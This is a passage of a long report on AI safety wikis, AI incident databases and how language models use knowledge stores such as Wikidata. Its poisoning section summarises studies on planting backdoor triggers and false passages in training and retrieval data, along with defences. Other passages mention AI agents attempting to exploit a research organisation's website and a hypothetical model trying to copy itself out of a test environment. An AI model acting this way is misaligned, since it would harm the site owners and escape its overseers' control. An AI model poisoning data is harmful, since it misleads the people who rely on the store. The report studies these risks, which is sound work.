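One person Arbital invited to write about mathematics made only a few small edits. The same person found writing almost too easy on Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site where someone else has already chosen the topic, an answer takes little time, and the asker often says thank you. An Arbital page took much longer and earned less credit. A founder of the Czech Wikipedia community added that Wikipedia's core editors stay partly for its internal hierarchy, its social rewards and the chance of gaining power, none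 of which a new site can offer immediately.

Yudkowsky thought nobody had really tried his design. It included incentives for writers, which the team never built, and he had said at the time that he didn't expect the existing versions to attract many users. Andreev instead came to think that the team should have stopped adding features and looked for users, preferably bloggers who would bring their readers along. For long stretches Yudkowsky was the only person seriously using the product, so the team had little way of finding out which features anyone else needed.

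The shortage of writers is well established, since Andreev and his critics agree on it and disagree only about its cause. Nobody knows whether an open site that rewarded writers would have done better. Readers also can't tell from Andreev's account how much of the outcome was due to the idea and how much to its execution, because the same few people changed the subject, the design and the leadership within about a year.

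### Wikis inside a live forum

Arbital's pages outlasted the company. Yudkowsky alone had written roughly 250,000 words, mostly on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. MIRI took over the software, but according to a comment collected in *Multiuser wiki*, by 2024 the site was going through another round of "slowly rotting away". Eventually nobody could log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. In February 2025, LessWrong's team moved the public pages into LessWrong's wiki (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, 2025).

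The team thought these articles deserved more readers. For *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* (2025), it picked about 20 pages, paid test readers to comment on the selection, and then arranged the pages in a reading order. Arbital's software was supposed to produce such sequences automatically. The imported pages still have Arbital's prerequisite links, but contributors can't add such links to new pages.

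LessWrong did adopt another Arbital feature, the lens, which is an alternative version of a page that readers open as a tab. A common problem on wikis is that someone who knows a subject well may want to rewrite a page completely, but the previous author is likely to defend the old text. Lenses keep both versions up, and readers' likes determine which comes first. LessWrong had previously let users vote on individual edits to reward good contributors, but according to the announcement this "didn't quite work out". Few people voted under the new system at first either. One of the people responsible said that much of the early score used to rank pages came from two people who had gone through the list themselves.

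LessWrong's wiki articles also double as tags on its forum posts. Someone who posts about confining AI can attach the relevant tag, and readers who click it see the article and a list of tagged posts. The Effective Altruism Wiki, which is part of the EA Forum, borrowed this idea. The Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Anyone with a Forum account can edit the wiki, and administrators review new articles.

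Tags solve part of the upkeep problem. The list of posts under a tag grows as people use the forum, even if nobody has edited the tag's article for years, and the article gets readers who came for something else. But a tag needs a precise boundary, and contributors to the EA Forum's wiki have had trouble deciding how "AI safety", "AI risk" and "AI alignment" should differ. On LessWrong, a tag with 136 posts was hard to find on the main list because nobody had liked its page.

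Wiki editors get little personal credit from a live forum, and the forum may even compete for their time. In *Should we use wiki to improve knowledge management*, a Forum user said they found writing posts much more motivating than editing a separate wiki about priorities in effective altruism, because readers were unlikely to notice who had written a wiki page. The work wouldn't help the writer's career, and nobody would talk to them about it at a conference. The same person had happily edited the Lithuanian Wikipedia, knowing that many people read it.

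### AISafety.info and its paid writers

Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started a question-and-answer site called Stampy that later became AISafety.info. It was meant to be a single starting point for everyone from sceptical newcomers to people who wanted to do research. People write the answers to common questions, and a chatbot answers unusual ones by searching a database of research and summarising what it finds, with citations.

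The site paid writers instead of waiting for enough volunteers. *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* offered up to five writers three months of paid work condensing existing material into short answers. *Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon* (2023) promised $2,500 a month for full-time work in the second round. Steven Kaas, one of the 11 people who had worked on LessWrong's wiki in 2012, led the writers. After two rounds, the site had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft, according to *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*.

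AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI to all audiences* (2023) reports grants of $46,000 and $54,000 for the writing. That is roughly $350 for each published answer, although the money also paid for drafts, and volunteers did some of the work. The site had 15,000 unique visitors in 30 days, before its organisers had done much to promote it. Arbital's best figure, 200 readers a day, amounts to at most 6,000 different people in a month. Kaas warned that the site's number was a poor guide to longer-term traffic, since links from a few posts can bring a brief rush of visitors.

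Miles was responsible for quality, and the team hoped to involve more outside experts. The team also recognised that a popular site could do harm if its views turned out to be wrong, or if it convinced readers that AI will be enormously powerful but not that it is hard to make safe. Those readers might decide to build it faster. Visitor numbers don't measure whether the site made readers more careful.

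AI Safety Info's funding ran low. In an undated appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, the organisers wrote that Stampy was "about to die" and that they had cut spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000. The appeal had raised $395 of its $40,000 goal, enough to run even the reduced operation for only about two days. Existing answers cost little to host, but someone has to notice when they go out of date, which happens quickly to answers about current AI systems.

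The Society Library, an American nonprofit that maps public debates, also pays people to do most of the work. Its map of AI safety arguments uses the kind of branching structure that Arbital rejected as too laborious. A paid team can do that work, but the map then depends on grants, as AISafety.info's answers do.

### The Longterm Wiki

AI has made writing the articles very cheap. Ozzie Gooen, founder of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), used the coding agent Claude Code to produce the Longterm Wiki, an encyclopedia on AI risk and related subjects. A language model writes every page, at a cost of $3 to $6 for a basic page and perhaps $10 to $30 for a better one. At $30 each, the 110 articles that the Singularity Institute planned in 2012 would cost $3,300, less than 1% of its budget.

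The wiki tries to represent a typical view among longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the distant future) and doesn't aim for neutrality. It contains many percentages and letter grades, and Gooen has warned that those without a citation may well be guesses by Claude. Gooen suggested that people could have their own language model read the wiki and summarise the relevant parts, but the model might then repeat one of these guesses without the warning.

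The project does more to measure its own errors than the older wikis did. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* (2026) gives the results of an automated comparison of 12,300 records with outside sources in March 2026:

| Result | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 8,618 | 70% |
| Contradicted by a source | 383 | 3% |
| Outdated | 22 | 0.2% |
| Other issues, such as a partial match | 2,047 | 17% |
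| Impossible to verify | 1,230 | 10% |

The page's headline accuracy rate is 96%. This is the number of confirmed records divided by the sum of the confirmed, contradicted and outdated ones, so it leaves out partial matches. Counting partial matches as errors would reduce the rate to 78%. The true rate is probably between the two, since a partial match could mean a wrong job title or just a missing date.

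Many of the checked records are simple facts, such as who works at an organisation or who published a report. Some are very odd, such as a personnel record that lists Brown University as a member of its own staff, which the software classed as unverifiable. This kind of check also can't assess an unsourced guess or show whether a page summarises an argument fairly. People outside the project would have to read a random sample of pages to find that out.

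Even when a wiki takes little effort to write, someone still has to maintain it. In June 2026 *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* announced that Gooen was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind and that QURI would have no full-time employees. The announcement names three software projects that QURI will keep running and two that it will close, but doesn't mention the wiki. Gooen had recently felt short of money for computing. He also wrote that this kind of work had been hard to fund, and that two funders interested in it had closed their programmes fairly quickly.

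### Comparing the projects

| Project | Scope | Writers | Existing community | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly AI risk wiki | About 110 articles on AI risk | Mostly paid (planned) | Partly | Never built; the institute expanded LessWrong's wiki instead |
| Arbital | Mathematics, AI safety, then debate in general | Mostly unpaid | Loosely tied to LessWrong | Company closed; pages moved to LessWrong |
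| LessWrong and EA Forum wikis | Terms that forum users need | Mostly unpaid | Yes | Part of the forums |
| AISafety.info | Questions about existential risk | Paid, with some volunteers | Partly, through Miles's audience | About 280 answers by its soft launch; later ran short of money |
| Longterm Wiki | AI risk, organisations and people | A language model | No | Thousands of records; future unclear |

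The clearest pattern is that pages survived when an active forum took them over, as happened with the 2012 articles and later with Arbital's. A forum already has readers, administrators and people who remove spam. One volunteer on LessWrong's old wiki said removing spam took 5 to 15 minutes every day. But the wiki then depends on the forum staying active. LessWrong was in decline in 2016, and if it had closed, Arbital's pages would have needed another host.

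Funding reliably got pages written but did not reliably keep them maintained. Grants paid AISafety.info's writers for a few months at a time, whereas an encyclopedia needs corrections for as long as people use it. A founder with $100,000 might therefore do better to spend half on writing and the rest on several years of part-time maintenance, ideally hosting the pages on a site where the intended readers already spend time.

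This advice is reasonable but uncertain, because the cases can't show which feature made the difference. The forum wikis had both a narrower scope than Arbital and a ready-made audience, and either could explain why they lasted. The cases are also very few and may be unusual. Most of the dead projects Andreev found in 2014 left no detailed account of what went wrong, and projects that failed before they had a website are even less likely to have left such an account.

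There is even less evidence of any effect on readers. One reader who had given up on understanding Bayes' rule learned it from Arbital's guide, together with a daughter. A LessWrong curator reported understanding several ideas about alignment more clearly after reading the imported pages. Neither described making a different decision about AI as a result.

AISafety.info nearly had a way to look for such effects. It planned to show different visitors different versions of its pages to find out which were easiest to take in and share. It could have used the same method to show some visitors an answer and others only a list of links, then asked both groups a few months later whether they had changed jobs, donated money or altered how they used or built AI systems.

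## AI incident databases and risk catalogues

Incident databases record harm that AI systems have already caused or nearly caused, whereas AI safety wikis mostly explain what AI might do in the future. The AI Incident Database relies on contributors and human editors, while a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, collects news automatically. The MIT AI Risk Repository instead lists risks that experts have described, whether or not they have caused harm.

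### From a public notice to a record

According to the AI Incident Database's account of its history, its builders found early entries by searching Google and reading promising links from the first three pages of results. Contributors now send in most of the material. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions by spring 2026. Of these, 84% came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each, and the rest came from an unknown number of anonymous people. Most contributors come across an article and submit it, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search foreign news.

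An editor then decides whether the source describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor's guide requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, some harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essential facts. To check the causal link, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. For example, if hackers exploit ordinary security failures to steal employee data that a company had collected to train a model, the theft doesn't count as an AI incident.

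An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops just before the victim transfers money would qualify. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually wouldn't. Editors can file a hazard, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, as an "issue" if it hasn't led to a qualifying event.

Incident 1825 concerns a self-driving bus that hit a wall in Toyooka, Japan, on the first day of a passenger trial. Under the guide's rules, a case like this goes through the following steps:

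1. **Source.** The city's notice, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, reports that the bus detected a large oncoming vehicle at 11:31 a.m. on 9 November 2026, swerved left and struck a stone wall. It was carrying six passengers, an operator and a safety officer, and nobody was hurt.
2. **Inclusion.** The event is specific, and the bus's driving system chose the manoeuvre. Editors ordinarily treat a collision as an incident even if it injures no one.
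3. **Grouping.** Editors search for an existing record of the same event before they create a new one.
4. **Description.** The record's title names the bus and the wall but gives no reason for the crash, because the city was still investigating.
5. **Classification.** Editors tag the bus itself and also the general class "automated driving systems", so that researchers can find it alongside similar crashes.
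6. **Updates.** If investigators publish a cause, editors attach their findings to the same record. A second crash of the same system, for similar reasons and with similar harm, would be a "variant", which the database treats as a distinct event.

Records vary widely in scale, but each counts as one incident. Incident 1824, the record before the bus crash, concerns a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people.

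### Automated news and published risks

The OECD's monitor builds its entries from news articles, without contributors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. Another model writes the summary and compares it with the ten most similar existing entries to look for duplicates. The system adds new articles to an event for only four days, so it is likely to treat later coverage as a separate event.

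This method collects far more entries but includes much that a human editor would leave out. On 10 November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed ban on Chinese data-centre parts and a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. The software classed both as hazards. The AI Incident Database's guide normally excludes forecasts.

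The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues risks that its researchers have extracted from published frameworks, linking each one to its source with a quotation and page number. The researchers classify risks by cause (whether a person or an AI acts, whether the act is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release) and by subject, using seven domains and 24 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that Version 4, released in December 2025, added nine frameworks and about 200 risks.

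| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT AI Risk Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an entry describes | A harmful or nearly harmful event | An event in the news | A risk named in a published framework |
| Who or what selects entries | Human editors | Language models | Researchers |
| Size | 1,460 incidents in spring 2026; newest record numbered 1828 in mid-November | About 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 | Over 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks |

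The catalogue is useful as a checklist because even the most thorough single framework left out about 30% of the risks found across all of them, as MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) reported in 2024. But the number of frameworks that mention a risk shows how much attention it gets, not how likely it is. According to MIT's digital economy initiative (IDE), 76% of the documents covered AI system failures and limitations, while only about 40% covered misinformation. That difference is weak evidence of which will do more damage.

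### Disagreements, gaps and duplicates

Experts often disagree about how to classify the same incident. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated 10 incidents from the AI Incident Database. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act, though 10 incidents are too few for precise figures. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) had people independently classify 150 of its 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the AI had failed.

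MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's records, so the researchers also compared eight models with the reviewers' agreed answers. Four did worse than chance at classifying the EU risk level. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with those answers on all five classification schemes at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the researchers revised the instructions using the same 10 incidents, so the model may do worse on new ones. The model may also have had an easier test than the reviewers, because it was compared with answers they had already discussed.

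*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) points out that the databases lack important details such as version numbers, even though a product can change completely while keeping its name. The record of Incident 1828 doesn't even name the models. In October 2026, AI agents run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs attempted to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch left the names out of its public report because it had not verified which models were involved. That is fair to the developers, but another company reading the record can't tell whether it uses the same model.

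Duplicates can distort a trend more than misclassification does. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an almost tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

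News-based databases also miss many harms. For a harm to reach one, someone has to detect it, recognise AI's role, record it and disclose it. The report then has to be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. If a kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each of these six stages, about 53% of cases reach the database, but at 50% per stage fewer than 2% do. A fatal robotaxi crash in California is likely to pass each stage. Harm from a lending algorithm that penalises certain postcodes in a country with little English-language press is much less likely to be recorded, because each victim may see only an unexplained refusal.

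Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that wealthy countries, famous companies and English-language reports are probably overrepresented, and advise editors to search local and foreign-language sources. The database includes such sources, as the bus crash shows, but a few editors and 123 named contributors can't follow all the world's local news.

### Why more records need not mean more harm

The number of records depends on three things:

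records = AI use × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

Suppose a database tracks harmful advice from chatbots:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 20 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 10 | 4 |
| Total harms | 100 | 80 |
| Share that reach the database | 10% | 25% |
| Records | 10 | 20 |

The number of records doubles because journalists have become more interested in the subject, even though total harm falls by 20% and each conversation is 60% less likely to cause harm. The error can also go the other way. If journalists lose interest, the number of records can fall while harm rises.

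Trends in AI incident data are hard to interpret. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that reports of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but use of AI and press interest in it also grew after ChatGPT's release. Atherton and McGregor warn that the date on which editors add a record can also mislead, because an incident and the reports about it may be months or years apart.

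The OECD also shows incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news, and that share has fallen. Using a share corrects for part of the growth in press coverage, but it doesn't measure risk per use. A surge of stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share even if AI systems were hurting more people.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate use and harm separately by combining OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT with estimates of how many Americans used chatbots. They estimated that US conversations in which users sought support over suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so total harm by this measure grew by about two-thirds, even though the share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%.

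The estimated trend is more believable than the totals. OpenAI measured the rate of bad responses on a set of challenging conversations, so that rate may be too high for ordinary ones, and the researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. Even with rough allowances for error, their model gave a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use fell. They could not classify the trend for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, partly because criminals don't report how often they attempt them.

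### What aviation has that AI lacks

The AI Incident Database takes aviation as a model. Its statement of criteria attributes an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 to decades of better safety systems and training. Better aircraft and navigation presumably contributed too, so the figure doesn't show what incident reports alone achieved. The figure does account for how much people fly. A similar adjustment is rarely possible for AI because companies publish so little about how people use their systems.

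Aviation's reporting systems depend on confidentiality, legal protection and professional investigators. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish them. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and recommends changes.

People can submit material to the AI Incident Database anonymously, but its records document public allegations, so it doesn't serve engineers who want to report a near miss in confidence. Because it is privately run, it also can't protect those engineers from dismissal or their companies from lawsuits. Its editors can't demand a bus's sensor data or a chatbot's logs, so they have to wait for someone else to publish the cause of an incident. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a policy centre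 at Georgetown University, recommends combining compulsory, voluntary and citizen reports with a government agency to investigate AI incidents.

The rules on near harm also matter for catastrophic risk. If a model tried to copy itself out of a laboratory's test environment and the environment blocked it, the AI Incident Database would probably not count this as an incident, because nothing outside the system's safeguards had to intervene. Editors could still file it as an issue. The Trajectory Labs agents, by contrast, left a record because they reached a real organisation's website. This exclusion keeps routine test failures from outnumbering the records of real harm. But blocked attempts may be the best available warnings of an accident that has never happened, and a researcher who counts only incidents would miss them.

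### Who uses the records

In *Funding the AIID* (2026), McGregor lists central banks, intergovernmental organisations and companies among those who rely on the AI Incident Database. Because the post is part of a funding appeal, it is better evidence that these bodies use the data than that the data improves their decisions. MIT's tracker, which depends on the same records, has supplied figures for the 2026 *World Disasters Report*. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project in which MIT and CSET researchers classified more than 1,000 governance documents by risk, industry and other attributes. Legislators could use these classifications to find risks that existing rules neglect.

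Incident records can also serve as a check on companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merges three databases into 1,901 incidents and compares each one with the public disclosures of the organisations that provided or deployed the system. This would make it easier to identify a company that never mentions a kind of harm it has repeatedly caused.

Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people working on AI risk, and 42 said they would use trend estimates if they could trust them. Stated willingness is weak evidence of what people will do, as the experiment with economists and Wikipedia showed. None of these examples describes a developer who read a record, changed a system and so prevented a second accident. Researchers could look for such an effect in the database's variants, since a successful fix should reduce repeats of the same failure in the same system.

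### Compulsory reports

Governments have begun to require some of the reports that volunteers can't obtain. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the rules as they stood in May 2026:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential impact | Serious incidents, to national authorities or the EU's AI Office |
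| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A similarly small group | Similar events |

According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and this presumably delays many of these reports. Australia may also require incident reports. After an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator with powers to demand such reports quickly, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's monitor. That would mean an AI incident changed policy, though nothing in the summary suggests that a database played a part.

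Compulsory reports could fill some of the worst gaps, because companies know which model version failed and often how many people were using it. The reports could also cover failures that no journalist has heard about. But the California and New York laws don't require public disclosure, and the EU's rules don't require authorities to combine their reports or share them with the public. If regulators don't share the reports, other developers will still have to learn about failures from the news. Regulators could avoid this by publishing summaries that omit names and trade secrets, and the AI Incident Database's editors could attach these summaries to their records. The OECD plans to add decisions by regulators and courts to its monitor, along with a form for open submissions.

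Even then, the compulsory systems would still miss most everyday harm. The California and New York laws cover only extreme events at a few companies, so neither would require a report of a wrongful refusal of credit or a scam that used a cloned voice. Public databases will still need contributors for those cases, and they will need surveys or companies' usage data for harms too common or too private to reach the news.

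## Tests of AI systems that read from and write to shared knowledge

Many people will see an incident record or a Wikidata statement only through an AI system that has read it. Chaudhri and colleagues argue that language models have gaps in their knowledge, and that a store people can examine and verify would help fill them. The LessWrong series on a crowdsourced store also predicted that AI systems using it would be safer. Researchers can test whether a store improves accuracy by giving a model the same questions with and without it. The safety claim depends more on what happens when AI systems write entries as well as read them.

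### Three routes from a store to a model

Suppose Istat publishes a new population figure for Rome, and a volunteer adds it to Wikidata. The simplest way for the figure to reach a language model is through its training text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and the model may then be able to recall the figure. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that knowledge in the weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to its source.

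With retrieval, software searches the store when a user asks a question and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. A new figure in the store is available as soon as the search covers it, and the model can cite the page it came from. A well-known early system of this kind took its passages from Wikipedia.

A model can also query a structured graph. For example, it can request the population field of the Rome entry and get the number with its date and reference. Queries can also combine facts that no single page contains, for example to list the Italian cities with over half a million people whose mayors were born abroad. But the query has to name exactly the right items and relations, which is hard for both people and models.

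### Learning the store by heart

Training a small model on text derived from an encyclopedia helps it answer factual questions. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) trained a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens of text derived from Wikipedia, mixed with ordinary training text. The model's score on SimpleQA, a test of short questions about obscure facts, rose from 7.2 to 23.5 out of 100. It outscored a general model with 405 billion weights but still didn't answer most of the questions correctly.

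Specialist texts have a similar effect. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 1.3 million scientific documents and then on worked questions and answers. They tested it on 250 expert-written questions about inertial confinement fusion, in which powerful lasers or similar devices compress fuel until it fuses. The extra training raised the model's score by 10.7 percentage points but made it worse on 53 questions. Four newer models without this training scored far higher.

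Corrections are a bigger problem. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They then trained the models on a different answer. When asked for the cure, the models gave the new answer, but when asked whether a particular substance was the cure, they could confirm both the old answer and the new one. The new training text hadn't included a statement that the old answer was wrong, and real updates seldom include one. Wikidata's "deprecated" mark does indicate that a statement is wrong, and a developer could turn such marks into training sentences, though the experiment didn't test this.

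Davidson and colleagues also found that leading commercial models recalled share-index prices, which many sources report, much better than winning lottery numbers, which few do. Training is therefore a poor way to teach models the "long-tail" facts that the LessWrong series aimed to collect, because models may barely learn a fact that appears in one entry and almost nowhere else.

### How many errors retrieval removes

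Models can answer almost all short factual questions correctly when they can look things up. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of the SimpleQA test, reports nearly perfect scores for models that can use tools such as search. GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1% on the original test, where about 3% of the reference answers are thought to be wrong.

Longer answers are harder. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, asked models 950 difficult questions with follow-ups and required them to cite sources for factual claims. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming questions, the researchers counted answers that relied on software packages or functions that don't exist. These are the percentages of hallucinations with and without web search:

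| Subject | GPT-5.2 without search | GPT-5.2 with search | Claude Opus 4.5 without search | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, though neither model improved in every subject. The rates without search overstate how often the models made false statements, because a true statement with a misremembered citation counted as a hallucination. Stronger models have since replaced both.

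Search did much more to stop models from inventing sources than to make them report sources correctly. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% with search, but 51.6% of its claims still said something the source did not support, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Fan and colleagues think the models may differ because they found different kinds of sources. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are often PDF files that the models could not open. This is modest evidence for encyclopedias as a source for AI, since a model can read the whole entry. None of these tests isolates what Wikipedia contributed, because the models could search the entire web.

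### Where the gain has shrunk

Radha and colleagues also let two models consult the scientific literature when answering the fusion questions. The score of Gemma 4, a smaller model, rose from 34.7 to 48.5 with one search system and to 49.4 with another. GPT-5.4 scored 63.2 without help and 63.9 or 64.5 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.4 still had room to improve, but more reading apparently didn't fix its remaining mistakes, which included serious physics errors.

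Retrieved passages can also lead a model away from an answer it would have got right. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) measures both effects and combines them:

net change = (share wrong without passages × gain on those) − (share right without passages × loss on those).

For a model with 7 billion weights, this was 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2, a loss of 3.0 percentage points. Even when the researchers supplied passages that were sure to contain the answer, the model gained only 4.2 points.

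The formula also shows why the benefit can disappear in a strong model. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly by itself, and passages fix half of its errors but spoil 2% of its correct answers. The net gain is 0.10 × 50 − 0.90 × 2, or 3.2 percentage points. If a successor answers 96% correctly and the other two rates stay the same, the gain falls to about 0.1 points.

But those two rates may change. *MRAG* (2026) tested one family of models, ranging from half a billion to 72 billion weights, on medical questions. The benefit of retrieval grew slightly with size because larger models made better use of the documents. Other medical studies found little benefit from retrieval. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) compared five models on ten sets of biomedical questions, using four search methods and four collections of documents. The best combination usually scored within one or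 two points of using no retrieval. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that switching from a model with 4 billion weights to a version trained on medicine added 6.8 points, while retrieval from a collection of exam explanations added no significant improvement.

These results suggest that a shared store helps current models most with recent, obscure or private facts, and least with textbook knowledge. An encyclopedia of AI safety would contain many recent or obscure facts, such as which laboratory changed its testing policy last month. It would help less with questions such as whether a training method is likely to make a model deceptive, where the difficulty is in the reasoning.

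### Asking Wikidata directly

*Wikidata Search Traces* (Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza et al., 2026) tested whether models can find answers by exploring a frozen copy of Wikidata with 262 million facts. Half of the 100 questions named the subject and asked for one fact about it. The other half were "multi-hop" questions, which describe the subject through other things that the model must identify first. For example, a question could ask which race was held at the Circuit de Monaco as part of the 1986 Formula One championship. A harder version describes the circuit only as a street circuit used for motor racing. Software checked that exactly one item in the copy satisfied all the conditions.

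The models used one of two interfaces. With direct calls, every result from the graph went into the model's conversation, where thousands of irrelevant facts could accumulate. With the program interface, the model wrote code that stored and filtered the results, and only the code's printed output entered the conversation.

| Model | Interface | Single-fact questions (of 50) | Multi-hop questions (of 50) |
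|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Program | 46 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Direct calls | 40 | 20 |
| gpt-6-luna | Program | 42 | 19 |
| gpt-6-luna | Direct calls | 40 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | Direct calls | 37 | 13 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Direct calls | 31 | 10 |

The better interface doubled gpt-6-luna's score on multi-hop questions. The model also made an average of 15,575 requests to the graph per multi-hop question instead of 13, so part of the gain may come from the extra searching that the interface allowed rather than from its tidiness. Qwen, which anyone can download and run on a single graphics processor, did best under both interfaces. It cost an estimated four cents a question with the program, which a small institution could afford.

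Chenene and colleagues didn't ask the models the same questions without Wikidata, so the experiment can't show how many errors the graph prevented. The correct answers also came from Wikidata, so a model that repeated a wrong date from the graph would have scored a point. A query does let a reader trace an answer to a particular statement and to its reference, if it has one.

### Poisoned sources and propaganda

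A model that relies on a public knowledge store is vulnerable to anyone who can write to that store. Data poisoning means planting false or harmful material where AI systems will learn from it or look it up, and experiments suggest that a tiny share of such material can be enough to affect a model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a training collection with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests.

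A larger collection doesn't necessarily make poisoned documents less effective. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in models of very different sizes. The fault was harmless and made the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger. Changing a model's answers about a widely reported fact is probably harder, since thousands of accurate documents would contradict the false ones.

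Wikipedia is an obvious target for poisoning because so many developers use it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) estimated that, without extra precautions, an attacker could have altered about 6.5% of the English articles in the copies that developers download. Poisoning can also affect models that retrieve passages to answer questions. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2024) added five false passages per question to collections of millions of passages, including two collections drawn from Wikipedia, and the models gave the false answer about 90% of the time. That figure assumes the false passages stay in place, whereas Wikipedia's patrollers remove most vandalism quickly. A small wiki with no patrollers would have less protection.

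Developers can defend against attacks by using only revisions that have survived for some time, recording where each document came from, and requiring several independent sources for an important claim. A structured store can also be a defence. Alber and colleagues caught 91.9% of the harmful content in the models' output by comparing it with a graph of established medical relationships. This is one of the best results for structured knowledge in AI safety, but the method requires a graph that the attacker can't edit.

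Propaganda sites try to influence chatbots on a much larger scale. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published millions of articles in 2024. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. A study published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review found that four chatbots repeated disinformation in only 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%. NewsGuard tested claims that the network was already promoting and asked some leading questions, which probably explains much of the difference.

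The Harvard article attributes the problem mainly to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published very little, so a search returns whatever else exists. If that is right, volunteers can help by writing sourced entries on neglected subjects before propagandists cover them. They also have to keep propaganda out of their own entries. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found nearly 2,000 links to the network on Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

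### When AI agents deliberate

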